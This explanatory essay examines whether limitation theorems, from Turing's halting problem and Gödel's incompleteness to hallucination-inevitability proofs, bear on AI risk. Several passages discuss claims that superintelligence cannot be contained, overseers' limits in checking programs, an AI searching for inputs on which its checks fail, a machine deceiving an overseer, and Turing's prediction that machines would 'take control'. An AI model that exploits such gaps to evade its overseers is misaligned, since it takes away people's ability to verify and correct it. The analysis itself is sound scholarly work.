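# Which theoretical limits on machine learning bear on AI risk

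## What does a limitation theorem say, and when would it matter for AI risk?

A limitation theorem is a mathematical proof that no system of a stated kind can do a stated task under stated conditions. The best-known ones date from the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing found questions in logic and computation that no mechanical procedure can answer in every case. Researchers have since proved limits on prediction, learning from data, checking software and particular neural network designs. People now cite many of these results in arguments about AI risk, meaning the risk of serious harm from AI through accident, misuse, or systems that pursue goals people did not intend and cannot correct.

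Writers draw opposite conclusions from limitation theorems. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* that an AI equal to human intelligence is "for mathematical reasons impossible". When the first edition came out, Smith's university, the University at Buffalo, contrasted it with Elon Musk's warning that AI could become "an immortal dictator", and said that this would not happen, "not ever" (*New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, 2022). According to a University at Buffalo summary, the core argument is that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain, and that mathematics cannot model such systems in the way an AI would require.

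The other camp argues that AI cannot be made safe. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a theorem of Turing's to argue that nobody could totally contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, changed this claim to "fundamentally impossible to control". *The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further still and concludes that no system is both "AI" and "safety-critical".

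The two camps could both be right, since a machine could be impossible to build and also uncontrollable if it were built. But they give conflicting advice about how much to worry. Most of the disagreement is about the steps that lead from the theorems to harm, and following those steps requires care about what each theorem rules out.

### The halting problem

A task is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly for every input. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved it undecidable in 1936.

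Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, fits the core of the proof into two lines. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has a checker, D, that always finishes and always answers the question correctly.
2. Programs are pieces of text, so a program can take the text of a program as its input, even its own.
3. Use D to build a new program, G. Given the text of a program p, G runs D to find out whether p stops when fed its own text. If D's answer is "stops", G enters an endless loop. If D's answer is "runs forever", G stops.
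4. Feed G its own text. If D's answer about this run is "stops", G loops. If D's answer is "runs forever", G stops. D is wrong either way, so no such D exists.

This is a diagonal argument: a proof that builds, for any given system, an input on which that system must fail.

Turing proved that every checker fails on some program, but that program can differ from one checker to the next. No single program defeats every checker. For any one program and input, the right answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so a useless checker that always gives that answer will be right about it. D fails on G because G was built using D's own workings. Another checker may handle G easily, but it will fail on a different program. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point in their glossary, where they explain that not every program is predictable, rather than that none is.

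Some hard cases are less contrived. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers greater than 2, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it as safe would prove the conjecture, which was still an open problem when he wrote.

### Worst cases and real sizes

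Turing's theorem concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest possible input. Average performance depends on how likely each input is, and an undecidable problem can be easy on almost all inputs. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines, simple model computers in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. If the tape has a left end, a randomly chosen program with many internal states nearly always sends the head off that end before any state repeats. To settle such a program, a checker needs to simulate only as many steps as the program has states. The share of programs it can settle approaches 100% as the number of states grows.

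It is unclear how reassuring this result is. The proof fails for machines whose tape is endless in both directions. For those, Hamkins and Miasnikov could identify only an easy set of about 13.5% of programs, those with no instruction to halt. They also note that if one counts every text as a program in a language like C++, nearly all programs are trivial because they fail to compile. Random programs also differ from the programs people write, and certainly from those an opponent would write. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs alongside deliberately self-referential ones and found the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". How much the result reassures us therefore depends a good deal on who picks the inputs and whether they gain from finding the bad ones.

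Undecidability also requires infinitely many possible inputs. Any task with finitely many possible inputs is computable, because a program can look up the right answers in a large enough table. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) uses this fact against the idea that computability theory could stop a machine from passing as human in conversation. If the conversation is limited to 10^20 bits, a table of suitable replies exists, although it would not fit in the observable universe. For Aaronson, the interesting question is therefore how much time and memory a task takes.

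Complexity theory studies how the amount of computation a problem requires grows with the size of the input, n. Theorists count growth like n² (polynomial) as efficient and growth like 2^n (exponential) as inefficient. In the subset-sum problem, for example, we are given n whole numbers and must decide whether some of them add up to a given target. Checking a proposed selection is quick, but trying every selection takes 2^n attempts. For n = 1000, the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the search finished, as Aaronson remarks of the same number in another problem.

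Subset sum is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated quickly into it, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for all of them. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that no fast exact method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it; this is the P versus NP question. A proof that a task is NP-hard therefore shows that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, but concluding that it has no fast exact method relies on a conjecture, though a very well supported one.

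A growth rate also doesn't determine how long an algorithm takes on inputs of any particular size. Aaronson gives the example of an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^n steps, which is exponential but far faster in practice than one that takes n^10000. He grants this objection, and also the objection that the worst cases may be rare. He replies that such running times seldom turn up among real algorithms, and that theorists have reason to think some NP problems are hard on average too, since modern cryptography relies on it. Dismissing a hardness result as only asymptotic therefore requires explaining why the case at hand is easy.

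### Five sources of impossibility

A task can be impossible for reasons other than undecidability and intractability. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty results that bear on AI, some from distant fields such as voting theory, and sorts them by mechanism into five categories.

| Category | Where the impossibility comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
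| Deduction | A finite set of rules has to settle infinitely many cases with certainty | The halting problem, which Rice's theorem extends to other questions about what programs do |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes produce the same observations | Behaviour alone does not reveal preferences: a lost game fits a player who wanted to win and played badly, and also one who wanted to lose and played well |
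| Induction | Many patterns fit any finite set of data | No-free-lunch theorems: averaged evenly over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well |
| Tradeoffs | Desirable properties exclude one another | Arrow's theorem: no voting system that ranks the options has every property on a short list of reasonable ones |
| Intractability | A solution exists but costs too much time or memory | No-flattening theorems: a neural network with few layers can need exponentially many parameters to match a deep one |

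The remedies differ from row to row. More data helps with induction but not with indistinguishability, and faster computers help a little with intractability but not with a tradeoff. Some limits are easy to avoid. The no-flattening theorems, for example, apply to shallow networks, so engineers build deep ones.

The entries also vary widely in strength. Brcic and Yampolskiy mark several as unproved, including Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it) and the "unexplainability" of AI decisions. They list Yampolskiy's own proof that AI is uncontrollable as holding "under degenerate conditions". They also found that some theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their use.

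### From "AI cannot do X" to "AI is safe"

The argument that we have nothing to fear from AI because a theorem proves it cannot do X is usually stated as a single step, but it has five premises.

1. No system of a certain kind can do X under certain conditions. (This is the theorem.)
2. The AI systems that people worry about are of that kind and work under those conditions.
3. The same limit does not bind people, who therefore keep an advantage over AI.
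4. An AI that cannot do X cannot cause serious harm.
5. The limit holds back the AI, and not its overseers, the people and tools that check whether it is safe.

Premise 1 is mathematics and usually sound. The other premises give four checks to run on any argument of this type.

Under premise 2, we check whether the theorem describes the real system. A proof about a machine that must answer every question correctly may have little bearing on one that can make mistakes or decline to answer.

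The humans check, which comes from premise 3, asks whether the theorem also applies to people. Very often it does. Aaronson stresses that when complexity theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that all experience suggests it is at least as hard for humans as for computers. Factoring large numbers, for example, is hard for both, though computers are much better at it. Even *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which argues for formal limits on language models, grants that the same incompleteness theorems apply to human mathematical reasoning if it is modeled as a finite system.

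Premise 4 gives the harm check, which is whether the harm requires what the theorem rules out. Running a fraud or starting a war, for example, does not require solving the halting problem, since people have done both without being able to solve it.

Premise 5 concerns whether the theorem limits the AI or those who check it. A limit on all computation applies to the monitoring software as well as the system it monitors.

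Logically, premises 1, 2 and 4 would be enough by themselves. If serious harm required X, it wouldn't matter whether people or overseers could do X. But premise 4 can rarely be shown in so strong a form. Usually the most anyone can show is that lacking X makes an AI worse at causing harm. Premises 3 and 5 matter because the result then depends on the opposition the AI faces.

The alarming argument is that overseers cannot do Y, so AI is unsafe, where Y is typically something like telling, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. This argument needs at least three premises besides the theorem. Overseers must be unable to limit themselves to programs simple enough to check, they must be unable to refuse to run programs they cannot clear, and nothing short of Y must be enough. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who are themselves worried about AI risk, conclude that 100% guarantees of safety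 are unobtainable but probabilistic ones are attainable. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods could, at best, leave "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which is a much weaker claim than the one in the press release. A small error rate may still be too high if a single error is irreversible, but that depends on the stakes, which the theorem does not address.

Finally, a limitation theorem matters for AI risk only if the AI actually encounters cases that the overseers get wrong. A program can be safe without a proof that it is, and most ordinary software runs without one. Such failures are more likely if an attacker, or the AI itself, searches for inputs on which the check fails. The program G in Turing's proof is such an input, built with full knowledge of the checker.

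It is useful here too to check whether the theorem also applies to humans. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the uncontrollability proof holds for any sufficiently complex agent that someone tries to control by explicit orders, including humans, and even for a person's attempts at self-control. Yet employers manage without a proof that each employee is harmless. Because the theorem covers humans as well, it cannot show what is special about AI. If AI is a special case, it must be for another reason, such as how much more than an employee it could do.

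### Chess as a trial run

Chess is a good test case for the checks because we already know that computers can beat the best human players. In *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (1981), Fraenkel and Lichtenstein considered chess generalized to an n × n board. They proved that deciding which player can force a win from a given position is EXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Hartmanis and Stearns had shown in 1965, using a scaled-down version of Turing's diagonal argument, that some problems in EXP have no polynomial-time method. So no polynomial-time method can play perfectly on boards of every size, and this result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

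The details of the rules matter, though. Aaronson notes that if the number of moves in a game may grow only polynomially with the board, the problem becomes complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Its intractability is then once again only a conjecture. Fraenkel points out that nim, a game of taking objects from heaps, has more moves than chess at moderate sizes but a very easy winning strategy, so the number of possible moves is not what makes chess hard.

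Suppose someone had argued in 1981 that, because of this theorem, machines would never beat the world champion.

The argument fails because the theorem is about growth as n increases, which implies nothing about a real board, where n = 8. A finite table of perfect moves for that board exists in principle, though it is far too large for anyone to have written out. The theorem also covers the worst positions on each board, which may not be the ones that come up in play.

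It does no better on humans. No grandmaster plays perfectly, and nothing in the proof gives people an exemption.

The harm check is decisive here, where the "harm" is the champion's defeat. To beat a champion, a machine only has to play better than the champion, not perfectly. Machines now defeat the best human players at chess, as Alfonseca and colleagues mention in a paper about a different limit, even though the theorem has been true throughout.

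The limit applies to both players and to anyone judging the play. A referee can see at once whether a move is legal, but on large boards, being able to tell in every position whether it is the best move would require solving the same intractable problem. On the ordinary board, a human expert who suspects that a program's strange move is a blunder will usually have to consult another program.

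## Does Gödel's theorem set a limit on machines that humans escape?

The chess theorem applies to human players as well as machines. The best-known argument for a limit on machines alone starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) that these theorems prove that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. If Lucas and Penrose are right, people can do at least one thing that no computer can.

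### The two theorems

Gödel's theorems are about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and of rules for deriving further statements, its theorems, from them. The system has to meet three conditions:

- It is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation.
- A program can list its axioms, and therefore also its theorems.
- It contains enough arithmetic, roughly the whole numbers with addition and multiplication.

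Gödel's two incompleteness theorems apply to any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list. The first is that every such system fails to prove some true statement of arithmetic. The second is that no such system can prove the statement that expresses its own consistency.

The theorems need all three conditions. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement, so it misses no truths. Taking all the true statements of arithmetic as axioms would leave nothing out, but no program can list them. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms.

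The true statement that a system S misses is its Gödel sentence, G. It works like this:

1. Give every formula and every proof a number. "The number k codes a proof in S of formula number m" is then a claim about numbers, which anyone can check by calculation.
2. Use a diagonal construction to build a formula G that is equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G in S".
3. Suppose S proves G. Then some number k codes the proof, and S can do the calculation that confirms it. So S also proves that G is false, which makes S inconsistent.
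4. If S is consistent, then, it does not prove G. No number codes a proof of G, and that is exactly what G states, so G is true.

The truth of the Gödel sentence G is not mystical. Krajewski (2020) points out in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that G is equivalent to the statement that one particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

The second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning above can be carried out within S, so S proves "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove that S is consistent, it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

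### Lucas's argument

Lucas argues in four steps.

1. A machine has a limited number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions, so we can write down its workings as a formal system.
2. A machine that models the mind must produce truths of arithmetic, because minds do. The truths it produces are the theorems of the system.
3. If the system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
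4. We can follow Gödel's proof and see that the sentence is true. So the mind can do something that the machine cannot.

Adding a machine's Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom does not help, since this makes a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Lucas extends the point to a machine with a built-in rule for adding Gödel sentences forever, which still has a Gödel sentence that is not on its infinite list. He grants that machines are better than minds in some respects and that the question they cannot answer is "niggling, even trivial", but one difference is enough for his argument.

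The problem is in step 4. Gödel's proof shows that G is true *if S is consistent*, and S can prove this conditional statement too. To outdo the machine, a person has to know that S is consistent. Most mathematicians accept that ordinary arithmetic is consistent, but following Gödel's proof does not help anyone tell whether an unfamiliar system is. Krajewski's example is NF, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. Its consistency was still an open question when Krajewski wrote, so nobody could say whether its Gödel sentence was true, even by reasoning from outside the system.

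A system that matched all of human mathematical ability would presumably be harder to judge than NF. To know that it was consistent, we would have to know that we are consistent. If we are formal systems of the relevant kind, the second theorem prevents us from proving this. If we are not such systems, we still need some reason to believe we are consistent, and people have made mistakes in logic and mathematics before. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system of logic that turned out to be inconsistent. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake.

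Lucas anticipated this objection. He replies that our inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because we drop a contradiction when we notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. This counts against the idea that we accept contradictions we know about, but it doesn't rule out one so well hidden that it has never come up, and Lucas admits that this is possible. He also argues that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that having to assume something doesn't make it true.

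Lucas's favorite reply is to treat the dispute as a game in which an opponent proposes a machine as a model of the mind and has to vouch for its consistency. If the machine is inconsistent, the proposal fails. If it is consistent, Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. Krajewski objects that no program can decide which machines are consistent, so an opponent who could always vouch correctly would already have powers that no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

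### Two replies about people

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a different difficulty. Nobody can write down a Gödel sentence for a system without knowing in detail how it works, and if the human mind is a formal system, it may be far too complicated for us to understand. Lucas's argument therefore shows only that either no formal system captures everything people can do in arithmetic, or any system that does is beyond our comprehension. Lucas answered that other mathematicians, and computers, could help him find the sentence. They might, but he would still need to know that the system was consistent, and people often have little idea what a program will do even when they have its full text.

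C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can see this and say so. The sentence is in English rather than arithmetic, so it doesn't prove a theorem about Lucas, and some philosophers have defended him against it. But it makes seeing the truth of such a sentence look less impressive, since anyone other than its subject can do it.

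### Penrose's version

Penrose's 1994 book has a version in which the thinker reasons about himself, so that no opponent has to propose a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows a summary by the philosopher David Chalmers:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures my reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that what I prove is true. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
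3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But on the assumption in step 1, F′ describes how I am reasoning now. So F′ both can and cannot establish the sentence.
6. The assumption was false. No formal system captures my reasoning.

Chalmers thinks step 2 is the weak point, and he tries to show that the claim to know one's own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself. If Chalmers is right, Penrose has refuted that claim, and the supposition that Penrose is a machine may play no part in the contradiction. Penrose replies that mathematicians make errors but can correct them, and that only their "unassailable" conclusions count. The computer scientist Drew McDermott finds this too vague to support the argument. Kempe's proof must have looked unassailable to many competent people for those eleven years, and it is hard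 to see how mathematicians could tell by introspection which of their convictions really are.

### Krajewski turns the argument around

Most mathematical logicians reject Lucas's argument, either because we might be consistent machines without knowing it or because we might be inconsistent machines. These grounds seem to conflict, but Krajewski notes that together they cover every case. He then gives a refutation that assumes neither.

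Suppose someone has a method that, given any machine, produces a sentence of arithmetic that the machine, if consistent, does not prove. The sentence need not be a Gödel sentence, or even true. Suppose also that a computer could follow the method, as it can follow Gödel's recipe.

1. Assume that the method's answers, taken together, are consistent.
2. Because the method is mechanical, some machine M lists exactly those answers.
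3. M is then consistent, so the method has to answer M with a sentence that M does not list.
4. That sentence is one of the method's answers, so M does list it, which is a contradiction.

The answers are therefore inconsistent, so anyone who accepts them all accepts a contradiction. A parallel proof shows that Penrose, who needs to answer only sound machines, must give at least one false answer.

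A defender of Lucas could say that Lucas's method is not mechanical. Krajewski replies that this assumes the conclusion. That seems right, though the conclusion could still be true. The defender could also answer only the machines he has good reason to think are consistent. But if he is wrong about even one, his defense fails because he has asserted a falsehood, since the Gödel sentence of an inconsistent system is false.

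None of this shows that minds are machines. According to Krajewski, Gödel's theorem rules out only the possibility that the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine and can also prove the sentence expressing that machine's consistency. Gödel took much the same position. In 1951 he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. He believed that minds are not machines, but he didn't think his theorem had proved it.

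### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Alan Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In a 1947 lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, an early design for an electronic computer, Turing considered the objection that a machine must sometimes fail to determine whether a formula is provable, while a mathematician would keep trying new methods until he found the answer. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and we forgive them. Turing said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", but if we let the machine give occasional wrong answers too, the theorems no longer determine how intelligent it can be.

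In a 1949 discussion in Manchester, recorded in *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing added that a machine that reaches a contradiction can go back over the steps that led to it. When the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson asked whether human beings do this, Turing replied that mathematicians do. The mathematician Max Newman said at the same meeting that Gödel sentences come from a definite rule, so a machine can produce them, which is the point Krajewski's theorem depends on.

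In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered what he called the mathematical objection by saying that although every particular machine has limits, nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of them. He added that finding a question one machine cannot answer correctly is a victory over that machine only, and another may be able to answer it. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior, and that any mechanical model of the mind has to be one particular machine. This is a fair reply, but it makes his argument much less useful to anyone who hopes for a human advantage over AI, because minds could differ from machines without having an advantage over them.

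Turing's point about mistakes also bears on whether Gödel's theorem applies to current AI. Language models contradict themselves, so the set of statements they produce is inconsistent, and the theorem does not apply to it. Lucas held that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to the theorem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam disagreed, and he seems to be right, at least for the theorem in its usual form. If a program can revise its conclusions indefinitely, there may be no program that can list the conclusions it finally settles on, and the second of Gödel's conditions fails. The theorem is a better fit for an AI that must put its results through a proof checker. As far as anyone knows, the formal systems in such checkers are consistent, and AI proved famous conjectures in them in 2026 despite Gödel's theorem.

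### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a more careful relative of Lucas's claim. They consider AI systems that may answer a question or abstain, and show that no such system can have all of these properties:

- It is accurate: it never makes a false claim, though it may abstain as often as it likes.
- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
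- It is human-level: whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The last definition is very demanding. Under it, a system that outperformed every living mathematician on a million problems would not count as human-level if it failed on one problem that a person can solve.

The proof uses the contrary program from Turing's halting proof, but here the checker can abstain. In the simplest case, the AI system, A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question.

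1. Write a program that asks A whether this very program stops. If A's answer is "it stops", the program loops forever. If A gives any other answer, or abstains, the program stops.
2. If A answered "it stops", the program would loop and A would have made a false claim. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
3. So the program stops. "It does not stop" would be a false claim as well, which means that A has to abstain.
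4. People who assume that A is accurate can go through steps 2 and 3 and conclude that the program stops. They have solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

Panigrahy and Sharan's full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. The result holds for finite running times too. For any time limit of T steps, they construct a program that does not stop within the limit. Anyone who trusts A has a short proof of this, but A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. Even if A always finishes and is allowed to report probabilities that are off by up to 0.25, there is a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

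The human advantage comes entirely from the assumption that A is accurate. A could work through steps 2 and 3 as well as any person could, but it cannot give the conclusion as its answer, because the program responds only to A's answer. A second AI system that assumed A to be accurate could solve the problem as easily as a person, although it would have a contrary program of its own. The theorem thus distinguishes a system from the observers who trust it, and some of those observers may be machines. They lose their advantage if A is inaccurate, because A might then answer "it stops", the program would loop, and everyone who had relied on step 4 would be wrong.

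We can build the same kind of problem about a person. Suppose a program displays the question "Will this program stop?" and gives Alice a minute to type her answer. If she types "yes", it loops forever, and otherwise it stops. If Alice never makes false claims, she can't type "yes", so the program will stop. She can see this too, but she can't say so within the minute. Bob, who trusts her, can say so, which means that Alice is not a human-level reasoner by the standard Panigrahy and Sharan apply to A.

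This is not quite an instance of Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem, which requires a program that contains the whole system under test. Nobody has Alice's source code, and Lucas was trying to settle whether she could have any. But the on-screen version doesn't need the source code, and she is stuck in the same way. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing for the strict superiority of human reasoning, and they distinguish their result from Lucas's and Penrose's.

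The first version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), called a system "safe" if it made no false claims. The published version calls such a system "accurate" and replaces "artificial general intelligence" with "human-level reasoning". The new wording is better because a reader who saw only the old title could have taken it as a proof that advanced AI cannot be safe. A system that makes no false claims can still do great damage, and an error about a contrived program may not hurt anyone.

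The published version adds a result closer to safety, about checking whether a program will ever enter a harmful state. The contrary program now does harm if A clears it, and otherwise does nothing harmful. An accurate A never clears it, so the program is in fact harmless. This limit applies to the overseers, who lose the use of a harmless program because they cannot approve it.

### Does harm require a Gödel sentence?

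Even if Lucas was right that every machine has a Gödel sentence which people can see to be true and the machine cannot, it is hard to think of a serious harm this would prevent. A machine does not need to prove its own Gödel sentence to steal money, break into a power grid or deceive an overseer. Lucas allows that we could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behavior. He denies only that one machine could simulate all of it, and a machine could be dangerous without doing so.

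The closest thing to an exception is an AI that won't act until it has proved its own reasoning consistent. Gödel's second theorem would block that proof, and the related Löb's theorem causes similar trouble for an AI that wants to prove its successor trustworthy. But an AI could skip the proof and rely on its track record, as people do. An opponent who knew the AI's code could also give it a program written to do the opposite of whatever the AI predicts, but the AI could decline to answer and carry on.

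In his 1951 talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing granted the premise that Lucas would later use. He said that however we construct the machine, there will be cases where it fails to give an answer but a mathematician could. Later in the talk, he predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage we should expect them "to take control".

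## Must language models hallucinate, and would that make them safer?

Turing's concession was about machines that fail to answer. Language models have a more troublesome failing, called hallucination, in which they state something false as if it were true. Since 2023, several papers have proved that models cannot avoid this entirely. If those proofs apply to real models, hallucination could harm people who rely on the answers, but it could also make a model too unreliable to do much deliberate damage.

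The proofs that language models must hallucinate come from two fields and have little in common besides the word "hallucination". Computability proofs construct a question that a given system must get wrong, but don't estimate how often such questions come up. Statistical proofs estimate how often a model will be wrong about facts that its training data barely covered.

### A truth built to defeat the models

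Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function that turns questions into answers. They represent the truth as another function, f, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every question. A model hallucinates with respect to f if, however many examples of f it trains on, it still answers at least one question differently from f. This definition is so broad that "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives some other answer, as does a correct reply worded differently from f's answer.

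The proof is a diagonal argument. List all the models in some family, treating each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. Suppose the first four models answer the first four questions like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
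| Model 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth (f) | no | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so model 1 is wrong on question 1, model 2 on question 2, and so on, and every model is wrong somewhere. The function f is computable, because we can find the true answer to question 50 by running model 50 on it and reversing the result. Xu and colleagues also make every model fail infinitely often by giving each question a true answer that differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, which requires more than two possible answers. A list can consist of a single model, so the theorem holds for any one model, whatever its design or training data.

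The weakness of the argument is that it decides what is true only after the models have answered. Nobody has shown that the facts of chemistry, or a railway timetable, form a function of this kind. And because f is computable, some program that isn't on the list gets every question in the bottom row right.

Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. This is true in a narrow sense, since we could ask a real model about f and it would get something wrong. It doesn't follow that the model will be wrong about anything people want to know. Their more natural examples are problems that take too long to compute. One is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least 2^n steps. A model that stops partway through such a list has hallucinated by their definition, even if everything it wrote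 was correct.

The proof is not specific to neural networks. A pocket calculator could have a row in the table, and so could a person if human thought is computable. Even if Lucas was right that it isn't, we could still add a row for a person's answers and reverse one of them. The only difference is that f might no longer be computable. So the theorem gives people no advantage.

Xu and colleagues make an exception for models that consult outside sources, such as a search engine or a database, because these supply information about f beyond the training examples. They still conclude that language models without external aids or human control "cannot be used automatically in any safety-critical decision-making". That may be sensible advice for other reasons, but a proof that a system will get at least one question wrong does not justify it, because the same reasoning would bar every pilot from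 flying.

### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal theorem and prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers on which every computable model hallucinates. They object that the number of questions a model gets wrong matters much less than the chance of being asked one. Suppose question 1 comes up half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes infinitely many errors, but its users see an error less than once in a million questions.

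They then prove that this situation is always achievable in principle. There is a training method that, for any truth and any distribution of questions, brings the probability of a hallucination as close to zero as one likes. The conditions are:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions that users will ask.
- Every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues think it would essentially be enough if the most frequent answer to each question were acceptable.
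- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, one also has to know how quickly long questions become rare.

The training method, called Rote Memorizer, stores every question in the data along with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. Given enough data, it will have stored nearly every question short enough to be common, but the amount needed is impractically large. An alphabet of 27 characters allows about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters, and the proof requires more examples than that to cover questions of that length. Suzuki and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, no method could do much better in the worst case.

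This theorem gives no reason to expect hallucinations to fade away, but it does help diagnose them. The diagonal argument would hold equally for a model that almost never erred, so it cannot explain why today's models err as often as they do. The cause must lie in the data, the training method or the amount of computation required.

Suzuki and colleagues concede that whether a tiny probability of error is tolerable depends on what the model is used for. Their first condition also fails if a hostile person picks the questions.

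### How much can a system answer if it is never wrong?

In both of these papers, a system usually gets no credit for declining to answer. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, counts only a wrong "yes" or "no" as a hallucination. A system that always abstains then never hallucinates, so he asks how much a system can answer without ever being wrong.

On some subjects it cannot even answer all the questions that have a discoverable answer. Imamura relies on a classical theorem, which we can prove with one more contrary program:

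1. Consider the programs that, when fed their own text, stop and print either "yes" or "no". Suppose that a system F always finishes and correctly reports what each of these programs prints. For all other programs, F may abstain.
2. Write a program G that takes the text of a program and runs F on it. If F's answer is "yes", G prints "no". If F's answer is "no", or F abstains, G prints "yes".
3. Feed G its own text. Because F always finishes, G prints something, so G is one of the programs that F has to get right. But G has printed "no" if F's answer was "yes", and "yes" otherwise. F has failed, so there is no such F.

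Anyone can find out what G prints by running it and waiting, so the theorem isn't limited to questions that no one can answer. Imamura gives the example of a formal theory to which Gödel's theorem applies. No system that always finishes can answer "yes" to every statement the theory proves and "no" to every statement it disproves, even if the system may abstain on every statement the theory leaves open, including its Gödel sentence.

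How much this matters in practice is unclear. Any such system must miss infinitely many provable or disprovable statements, because a lookup table could fill any finite number of gaps. But the missed statements can again be a very small share of the total, and Imamura doesn't estimate how often people would ask about them. The limit also doesn't apply to some subjects, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication and the elementary algebra of the real numbers, where a procedure can settle every statement.

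The obstacle is also partly one of patience. If a system may run forever, it can look for a proof and a disproof side by side, and it will eventually find whichever exists. There is just no point at which it can be sure that more searching would be useless. (For certain harder pairs of sets, Imamura shows, even unlimited patience is not enough.)

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, reach a similar place from a different direction. By consistent reasoning they mean giving the right answer to a problem however someone words it. One of their examples is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at different rates. How long should each treatment last if the total time is to be as short as possible? The answer is to use only the faster one. For collections of problems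 like this they prove that:

- If each problem comes in only one wording, some AI solves all of them without ever being wrong.
- An AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, even with unlimited time and memory.
- No separate checker can tell, for every input, whether that AI was right, and one that uses randomness cannot do so with a probability above one half.
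- Some problems have a correct answer that an AI can give, but no AI can supply a logically correct explanation of it.
- An AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid error. Within a time limit it either gives a correct answer with an explanation or gives up, and with enough time it solves every problem in the collection that has only one solution.

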